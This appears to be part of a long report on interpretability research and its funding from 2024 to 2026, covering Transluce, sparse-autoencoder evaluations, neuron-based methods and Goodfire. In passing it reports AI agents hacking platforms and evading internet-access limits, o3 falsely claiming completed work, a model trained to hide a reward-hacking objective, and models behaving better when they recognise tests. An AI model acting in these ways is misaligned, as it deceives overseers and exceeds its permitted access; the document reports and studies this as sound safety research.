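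For interpretability, which causes donors choose could matter more than the size of the boom. Suppose donors did give $40 billion a year and 5 percent of it, or $2 billion, went to AI safety. If interpretability got the same 0.8 percent of that as before, it would receive $16 million, less than a third of Goodfire's Series A. But donors who had worked at Anthropic might care more about interpretability than Coefficient Giving's staff do, and a few of them could make its share much larger.

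Coefficient Giving cites this prospect as one reason for spending faster now, since organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a large increase well. Its funding sources are also changing. Good Ventures still provides most of the money, but other donors supplied more than $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

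Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that if the next wave of AI safety funding depends on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings, independent scrutiny is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan notes that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. A fall in the companies' share prices could leave their critics short of money, and donors who still hold shares would have a financial reason to dislike a damaging finding. Interpretability researchers could face this conflict of interest directly, because the method they are testing may be one that their donor's company invented.

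Berger replies that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that philanthropy has to pay for this work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune, although Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. In an October 2026 post, Coefficient Giving set out a more concrete safeguard. When it or Good Ventures invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, the equity goes by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither profits from the policies it supports. This rule, which Manifund describes, doesn't cover shares that other donors own.

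Donors could reduce the dependence by selling their shares before they give, or by promising several years of funding at a time. A grantee keeps the money it has already received if the share price falls, though it may still want the donor to renew the grant. Some funders avoid the conflict altogether. The Astralis Foundation, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and planned to raise its giving to around $100 million in 2026. Its priorities are international cooperation and building up AI safety and governance work in Asia and Europe, so little of that money is likely to go to interpretability researchers.

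## Transluce: a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations

Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that tests AI systems. It already has the conflict of interest that Stan described, because Anthropic employees supplied about a third of its revenue in 2025. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched it in October 2024, five months after Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. Steinhardt runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field, with Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Schwettmann came from MIT, where she had worked on using AI agents to run interpretability experiments.

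### The case for public tools

Transluce's founders argued in their launch letter that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own safety, because an honest assessment may cost them money. They said outsiders therefore need good tools for examining models, and the public needs to be able to check those tools. Transluce planned to publish its software and test it on open models, where anyone could repeat the analysis, before taking it to the big laboratories and governments.

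The founders also argued that a model's activations, training data and possible answers are far more than people can read, so they wanted to train AI systems to read them and report back in plain language.

A commenter on the letter objected that developers will learn to score well on any public test, whereas an evaluator who keeps a test private at least knows how many times a company has tried it. This is a real drawback of openness, but it applies more to a fixed set of test questions than to software for looking inside a model, which has no pass mark. Transluce has since worked on both.

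### Descriptions for 458,752 neurons

Transluce's first interpretability result was a plain-English description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Goodfire put into Ember two months later. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built on earlier work in which GPT-4 described neurons in the much older GPT-2. They first ran a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages through Llama and saved the passages on which each neuron was most active. They kept each neuron's positive and negative activations separate because the two can mean different things. For example, one neuron was strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

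A second model, the explainer, took 10 to 20 of these passages and generated a description of what they had in common. A single description was often wrong, so the researchers generated many and scored each one with much the same test Cunningham and colleagues had used for SAE features. A third model, the simulator, predicted the neuron's activations on new text from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The new text consisted of 20 passages that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones, which penalised descriptions that were too broad.

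For one neuron, the passages included the word "NOTABUG" from a software bug report, the Italian "stabilito" and a Russian word containing the Cyrillic letters for "ab". The explainer's guesses varied widely in quality:

| Proposed description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
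| Certain technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

Choi and colleagues trained the explainer on the best of 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons. Without this training, it would have needed about 150 explanations per neuron to match what it achieved with 50. For the final database, they used the best of 25 explanations from the trained explainer for each neuron. The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

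They also compared the automated descriptions with ones written by one of the researchers, who spent six hours describing 100 neurons and could revise each description after seeing the simulator's score. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. At that pace, a person would have needed about 27,500 hours to describe all the neurons, even if they covered only positive or only negative activations for each one.

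The comparison somewhat favoured the automated descriptions, because the simulator had been trained on descriptions like the explainer's. When a larger Llama model without that training was used as the simulator, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The automated descriptions still scored higher, so it seems fair to say that they matched a careful human's.

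It is less clear how much can be learned about a neuron from a good score, because Choi and colleagues wrote and scored their descriptions mostly on the text that activated each neuron most strongly. Bricken and colleagues had warned against this shortcut, and Choi and colleagues acknowledged that the descriptions might not fit weaker activations. Transluce had therefore not shown in 2024 that the superposition hypothesis was wrong or that most neurons have only one function.

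### Switching neurons off

The descriptions made a model's neurons searchable. Transluce built an interface called Monitor, in which a user asks Llama a question and sees the neurons that influenced the answer, grouped by topic. The user can then switch off a group and ask again.

Transluce's best-known example was a question that many chatbots got wrong in 2024: whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Llama chose 9.11. Monitor showed active groups of neurons for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. Llama may therefore have read the numbers as dates or verses, since 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Llama gave the right answer when these neurons were switched off.

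A user described a similar case under the launch letter. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no Rs. Monitor identified active neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is also an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama's answer changed to two. Both examples are persuasive because the cause was surprising and easy to test. But each involves only one question, and a fix for one question may harm the answers to others.

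All of this worked on ordinary neurons. Choi and colleagues noted that their method could also describe SAE features, but they found neurons useful enough without the expense of training an SAE. They saw "bible" neurons activate on text unrelated to the Bible and thought superposition might be the reason. Anthropic's researchers had treated this kind of unrelated activation as a reason to replace neurons with features. Choi and colleagues thought it might also cause some of the model's mistakes, so they considered it worth being able to see.

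A donor to Transluce in 2024 was mainly betting that AI could automate the work of understanding AI, whichever unit of analysis turned out to be right, rather than simply backing Anthropic's method. Anthropic's papers may well have made that donor more interested in interpretability, but Transluce's results would have stood even if dictionary learning had failed.

### From neurons to behaviour

Transluce studied model behaviour from the start. One of its launch projects trained "investigator agents", which search for prompts that make another model behave in a given way. The agents need only the model's answers, so unlike Monitor, they also work on models whose weights are secret.

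Very rare behaviours are hard to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who reads 100 answers has a 1 percent chance of seeing it, and an investigator that learns only from successes has almost none to learn from. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce* explains that the laboratory therefore worked out a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's answers meet a written description. An investigator can learn from this estimate even before it has produced the behaviour. According to Transluce, investigators trained this way found that some open models would recommend self-harm to users in realistic conversations.

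In April 2025 Transluce published tests of OpenAI's forthcoming model o3, which often claimed to have done things for the user that it had not done. The laboratory's most widely used product, Docent, helps people find such problems in long transcripts of AI agents at work. More than 25 organisations had used Docent by the end of 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the hedge fund Bridgewater, and it was used in the pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4.

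Transluce returned to studying model internals at the end of 2025, with four publications in less than six weeks. One was the study by Arora, Wu and colleagues that found that neurons describe a model as compactly as dictionary-learning features do. Another trained models to explain their own computations. A third extracted what a model had inferred about its user.

The fourth, on "predictive concept decoders", came closest to dictionary learning. One network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, much as an SAE does, and a second network uses only that list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. An SAE learns to rebuild the activations, whereas the decoder learns to answer correctly, which is closer to what a safety researcher wants. The decoder can still give wrong answers, and these are easy to believe when they are fluent.

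Transluce's emphasis has since moved a long way towards behaviour. In September 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had used a public web-security service to get around limits on their internet access. While looking for ordinary statistics, agents had also tried to break into three public data providers, apparently without success. The researchers linked two of these attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed attempts and found no sign that agents had obtained anything not already public.

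These investigations relied on public records of web traffic. Interpretability methods could not have helped, because outsiders had no access to the models involved.

Transluce's *Research* lists 29 publications up to 6 November 2026. Three are a founding essay and news items. Of the other 26, about seven are mainly about what happens inside a model:

| Period | Research publications | Mainly about model internals |
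|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3 | 2 |
| 2025 | 7 | 4 |
| January to early November 2026 | 16 | 1 |

That makes interpretability about 27 percent of the total, but only 6 percent of the output in 2026. The only interpretability item from 2026 is a study of "activation oracles", models that answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, on networks with a trillion parameters. The count is rough because two overviews of Transluce's plans for AI-driven oversight could arguably go in the last column, three of the 2026 items are short posts by volunteers, and one large interpretability project may take more staff time than several other projects combined. Still, a donor who supported a laboratory that described neurons in 2024 was mostly supporting one that tested and investigated AI systems by 2026.

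Some of Transluce's admirers seem untroubled by this. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, recommended it to donors in a comment on its fundraising page. He listed Docent first among his reasons, but also praised Transluce's argument that researchers can trace a model's computations through ordinary neurons and don't need "fancy things".

### Who pays

Transluce's *Our Purpose* thanks "a variety of philanthropists and foundations", and names Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that helps new AI safety organisations get started. *Our Purpose* does not say how much they gave. Transluce's funding pages also omit its total revenue, so outsiders can compare its funding sources only as percentages.

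Around the end of 2025, Transluce set out to raise $11 million for the year, about a fifth of Goodfire's Series A. It proposed to spend 60 percent on expanding its existing research, with ten times as much computing power, and 15 percent on testing new models and urgent public risks. Governance work and new projects would get 10 percent each, and overheads the remaining 5 percent. The budget had no separate line for interpretability.

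Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of this through Manifund, a website where people fund safety projects. Manifund's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists four donations of $10,000 each and one of $250, about 2 percent of the goal. These donations are weak evidence about Transluce's fundraising as a whole, since large donors can give directly, but small public donations evidently don't sustain the laboratory.

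Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says that 32 percent of the lab's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. The companies themselves paid nothing, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind evidently used Docent for free that year. Transluce, which works as a contractor to the European Union's AI Office, put its earned income at about 20 percent of its funding. If that percentage held for all of 2025, foundations and other donors supplied roughly two fifths of the revenue.

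The 38 percent from employees probably understates the share of money tied to AI companies, because Transluce counts people as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. It would not count a former Anthropic researcher who still owned shares, or an outside investor.

### The conflict and the safeguards

People who own part of Anthropic are paying for a laboratory that evaluates Anthropic's models. Even if no donor asks for a favourable result, the staff may hesitate over a damaging finding about Anthropic, or spend longer checking it than they would for another company, if they know that a third of their budget comes from Anthropic employees. The donors would also benefit if Transluce embarrassed a competitor.

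A more innocent explanation for the donations is that Anthropic's staff understand the research and their company uses Docent, so they can judge Transluce's work better than most philanthropists can. Transluce had spent its first year showing what people could do without Anthropic's own method, so the donors were evidently not just promoting that method.

Under its policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, Transluce refuses money that would let a funder control what it publishes or put any subject off limits. It holds no shares in AI developers. No one may evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's close competitors, or the employees of either. It may do paid evaluations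 if it discloses them, but had done none when the policy was last updated. These rules will matter more now that Transluce has an assessment agreement with OpenAI.

Disclosing money from competitors is a useful addition because Anthropic's employees could gain from bad news about OpenAI. The recusal rule doesn't cover this conflict, since it would let someone with a large stake in Anthropic evaluate OpenAI's models. "Significant" is also not defined by a figure. None of these safeguards can stop a donor from quietly giving less the next year.

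Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to publish rules on conflicts of interest. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Meeting it is therefore weaker evidence of independence than meeting an outside group's standard, although few other standards exist for this kind of work.

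Transluce's 2026 investigations give some idea of how it behaves under pressure. Cable and colleagues published evidence against OpenAI even though OpenAI employees had donated to Transluce the year before. But Anthropic employees had given five times as much, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a similarly damaging report about Anthropic would be a better test. None of the five summaries in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* names an Anthropic model. That may only reflect which agents left traces in the records, and in two cases the investigators could not tell whose agents were involved.

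## How later research tested the dictionary-learning results, 2025 and 2026

In the first three months of 2025, three research groups compared SAEs on practical tasks with methods that need less compute, and the SAEs usually lost. The best results for SAEs came from searches where nobody knew beforehand what to look for. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic questioned whether anyone needs a learned dictionary to interpret a network.

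### Steering and detection against cheaper tools

The broadest comparison was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope features and had a language model write passages with and without each concept. They then tested how well each method could detect a concept in a passage and steer the model to include that concept in its answers, using Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

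A judge model gave every steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, an answer that talked about a bridge but ignored the user's request for a recipe scored zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
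|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Difference in means, which Templeton and colleagues had used to build their probes, subtracts one average from another.

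The SAEs were at a disadvantage because the researchers picked each feature by its automated label, while ReFT-r1 and difference in means learned from examples. When the researchers used the examples to pick the feature, detection rose to about 0.92, but steering did not improve. The rise suggests that bad labels had caused most of the detection gap.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a reason for the poor steering. A feature that is active when a concept appears in the input may do little to put that concept into the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better, about as good as methods that learn from labelled examples. But even three times the original score would be only about 0.5, well below the score for prompting alone.

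*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs under conditions that should have suited them. The researchers trained classifiers on 113 datasets, using either a model's raw activations or its SAE features. They made the task harder by supplying few examples, making one answer rare, corrupting some labels, or testing on data unlike the training data. They hoped that a short list of meaningful features would stop a classifier from learning noise.

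SAEs outperformed other methods on some datasets. To test whether they would help a practitioner, the researchers simulated someone who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on held-out data. Adding SAEs to the available methods did not consistently improve the results. The researchers also found that simple methods without SAEs could expose mislabelled examples and misleading cues, which had seemed to be a strength of SAEs.

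Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a task an AI company might want done, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The hard part was getting a classifier to recognise kinds of harmful request absent from its training data, such as new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on these. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Training the SAE on chatbot conversations, as Goodfire had done for Llama, closed only about half of the gap.

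Reconstruction error is one possible cause. If the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct contained the information about harmful intent, a probe on the raw activations could use it, but a classifier given only the SAE's features could not.

The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They kept SAEs as one tool among several, and Google DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope collection in December 2025. This study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But the two researchers had also helped build Gemma Scope, so they had reason to want SAEs to succeed.

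All three studies tested concepts that the researchers had already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. They say SAEs are better suited to finding problems nobody has thought of, as Templeton and colleagues had suggested.

### Features in random networks

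Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are open to mistakes similar to one demonstrated in a 2009 brain-scanning study. These methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. In the 2009 study, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Their standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the number of them.

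Researchers tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had another model describe the features. In many settings, the descriptions and the SAEs' reconstructions scored about as well as those for the trained models.

A random network still receives real text, and different words still produce different activations. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a single word, and a description like "the word stop" easily scores well. Bricken and colleagues had seen many such features in their shuffled model.

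This weakens any claim that depends on average description scores, including part of the case for the Claude 3 Sonnet features, but it does not affect the steering experiments. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but an average can't show how many. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is, and test it against a specific alternative.

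### Searching for a planted objective

Sam Marks, whose postdoctoral research Open Philanthropy had funded, later joined Anthropic and helped run a test much closer to the purpose of AI safety research. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it.

The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. They wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents and rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. It then exploited others that were only described in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal that this was its aim.

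Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found its aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find the aim.

This was a success for SAEs in an investigation whose answer the auditors did not know. But the winning teams also had training data that openly discussed the flaws, and they all used it to some extent. No team had the data without the weights, so the contest can't show whether a text search alone would have been enough.

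A larger experiment, *AuditBench*, was less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. Tools that look inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need no access to activations and instead use a second model to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. Some tools worked well by themselves but did not help the agent, so part of the problem may be that the agent used them badly.

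### Tracing how Claude reaches an answer

In March 2025 Anthropic used dictionary learning to show the steps between a question and an answer, which a probe can't do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the SAE with a transcoder. Where an SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others as the model produced one answer.

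*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. In another test, where Claude was completing a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. Suppressing them made it write a line ending in "habit" instead.

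Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs also don't show why the model attends to one earlier word instead of another, which is what matters for some questions.

One of the best-known examples, the question about cities, states and capitals, could be traced with a simpler tool than a trained dictionary. Arora and colleagues used the ordinary neurons of an open model and found small groups of them for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these groups changed the answer. They also tested subject-verb agreement without a dictionary, and about 100 neurons were enough to control what the model did.

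### Features in safety assessments

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the report published with the model, describes a more practical use of features. The researchers looked for SAE features whose activity on prompts that test for misbehaviour increased during training. Many of these features concerned fake or suspicious content, or AI safety tests. Suppressing some of them made Claude misbehave more often in certain tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested.

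The dictionary helped here by listing what had changed, so the researchers did not have to guess. They could also suppress test awareness with directions made by contrasting two sets of prompts, so they did not need the dictionary once they knew what to look for. For the later Mythos model, Anthropic measured test awareness with a linear probe.

OpenAI's researchers found something similar with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it malicious in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to compare a model before and after such training, and found that one feature, which they called a toxic persona, largely controlled the effect. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) achieved much the same kind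 of control in a smaller open model with a simple difference in means, so the SAE was again more useful for discovery than for control.

Anthropic has also developed a way to read a model's internal concepts without a dictionary of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian records how much each output would change after a small change in each activation. For each layer, the researchers average Jacobians over many positions in text to get a fixed calculation that converts activations into the words the model is ready to output. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the unfavourable study of SAEs as classifiers, is a co-author.

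### The return to neurons

The 2025 studies mostly tested whether SAE features are useful. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata challenged the reason for using them, the belief that superposition makes single neurons unreadable.

Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image model that had supplied the classic examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and no increase in size. A shortage of neurons therefore can't have been the whole cause. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they have too few neurons,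 because the small versions should then have combined them the most.

According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts simply detects a V shape that both have in common. In another founding example, which Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019, information about cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. Superposition requires some later neuron to read that information back out, but Cammarata reports that none does.

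Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion in language models to neurons that come to detect more things by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the audit of Qwen3-32B, about 7 percent of the neuron poles had two related functions and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

It is hard to decide what counts as related. A determined reader can find some connection between almost any two things, and a V shape is the sort they would find. The case needs tests that don't depend on anyone's sense of what is related.

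The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also from Goodfire, supplied some of these in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each word to a few of many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of those neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions could be used to predict the neurons' behavior.

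Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time, but a description that is much too broad could also pass this test. Simulation is a harder test. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations guessed from the description. This undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

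Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, reached a similar view with a different method, the J-lens, which shows what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds the word "John". Transluce's automated description of this neuron covers only what activates it and does not mention John.

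They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A single fact usually depends on many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it. However, their 1 percent estimate for neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once depends on the lens's accuracy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions add noise to the J-lens average, and that a version that discards the worst of this noise more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

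*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons, which avoid the expense of training a dictionary, on some of the practical tasks that SAEs had done badly on. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they don't replace probes either. But steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had planted by further training. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

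### What remains of superposition

If these findings are right, they remove one reason for dictionary learning, but they don't show that concepts never overlap. Each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B adds a fixed direction, multiplied by its activation, to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, which makes 112 directions per dimension. They can't all be perpendicular, so they must interfere with one another unless few are strongly active at once. This is the same problem as fitting three colours into two neurons, and it exists even if every neuron represents exactly one concept.

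The 2026 studies therefore affect the 2023 and 2024 papers differently. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on a layer of neurons because they thought those neurons were uninterpretable. The new studies challenge that premise directly, although they used much larger models than the one-layer model in the 2023 paper. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues worked on the residual stream, which has no neurons and also receives the output of the attention layers, so a dictionary may still be a sensible way to interpret it. But researchers could also look at which neurons wrote to the stream, which would reduce the need for a dictionary.

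Critics have mostly objected to the size of the claims. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford, who worked on *AxBench*, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems easier. Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

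The most concrete reply is about numbers. inneratom-ai pointed out that the 92.2 percent figure comes from one model and leaves out a block of neurons that is always on. With that block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 percent. For ordinary models without a router, these are the counts behind the finding that larger models need more neurons for each word or piece of a word:

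| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

A person could not read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word, but AI agents might be able to. Answering a particular question may also take far fewer neurons, as it did in the tests by Arora and colleagues. inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the models sorting text into similar groups before it reached the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used.

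Another doubt, raised by testingthewaters, is whether the results apply to the leading laboratories' own models, whose designs are unpublished. testingthewaters expects at least some of the results to carry over. Only staff at those laboratories can check this. The neuron studies from Goodfire and Anthropic's fellowship programme report results for open models.

### The 2024 claims by December 2026

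| Claim | Standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs find recognisable concepts in large models | Held | Several laboratories have found and used them, though average description scores prove little |
| Changing a feature changes behaviour as its label predicts | Held for selected features | Many features steer badly, and prompting usually works better |
| Features can reveal problems that nobody was looking for | Held in a few cases | The auditing game and the Sonnet 4.5 assessment |
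| Features are much easier to understand than neurons | Weakened | Better tools made most neurons readable in the models tested |
| Superposition makes a dictionary necessary | Weakened | Overlap in the residual stream remains likely, but neurons offer another way in |
| SAEs could be better than probes for safety work | Weakened | Probes won where researchers had labelled examples |
| Claude 3 Sonnet's deception features would catch lies reliably | Untested | Outsiders have no access to its activations |
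| A large enough dictionary would cover nearly all of a model's concepts | Untested | Templeton and colleagues thought the computing cost untenable |

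## Goodfire in 2026: a billion-dollar valuation, acquisition talks and work for OpenAI

Goodfire built its first product on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and by the spring of 2025 most of the unfavourable test results for SAEs were public. On 5 February 2026 Goodfire announced a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion, about six times the $200 million valuation of its Series A ten months earlier. It retired its SAE service the same month.

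### Who invested, and what Goodfire planned

B Capital, which already owned shares from the Series A, led the round. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, South Park Commons and Wing, also Series A investors, invested again. B Capital's willingness to pay this price is harder to interpret than an outsider's would be, because an existing shareholder has usually seen more of the company's results but also makes a paper profit when the price goes up.

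The new investors were DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation was offering grants for interpretability research that spring. Salesforce Ventures had also invested in Anthropic in 2023. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors, although its list ended with "others". If the valuation includes the new money, investors bought 12 percent of the company for $150 million. Goodfire had now raised $207 million in total.

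Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on what it calls a model design environment, a platform for examining a model, changing it, and monitoring it once it is in use. The company expected customers to use the platform for "intentional design", which means using interpretability to control what a model learns, and for scientific discovery, by extracting knowledge from models that outperform human experts.

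Ember had been open to any paying customer, but Goodfire now wanted a small number of close partnerships with organisations building advanced or high-stakes models. It named Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. This makes the valuation somewhat easier to understand, because a few large contracts could bring in much more than selling Ember at its published prices. Later that February, Goodfire described how it collected activations from a model with a trillion parameters, a skill it would need to work for a leading laboratory.

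### Alzheimer's disease and other results

In its funding announcement, Goodfire reported a finding about a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente, a healthcare start-up and one of Goodfire's first customers, had built the model. Goodfire's researchers found that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire said that the scientific literature had not described fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's, and called this the first major discovery in the natural sciences to come from reverse engineering a large model.

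If the finding is right, it goes further than Goodfire's work on the DNA model Evo 2, where the highlighted features matched things biologists already knew. Others can easily check it, because a laboratory can measure fragment length without using the model. But a model can rely on a pattern that has nothing to do with the disease. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood longer than healthy volunteers' blood, the fragments might differ in length only because of the storage time. Ruling this out would take samples from other clinics. Goodfire did not give the number of patients or an error rate in the announcement.

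Goodfire did not credit the discovery to dictionary learning, and by then it had several other methods, including stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), developed in 2025. SPD breaks down a model's weights, rather than the activations they produce, as an SAE does. According to SiliconANGLE, the basic test is to remove a component of the model; if the answer stays the same, the component played no part in producing it. SPD removes components in random combinations because removing them one at a time could be misleading when two components do the same job and either is enough to produce the answer.

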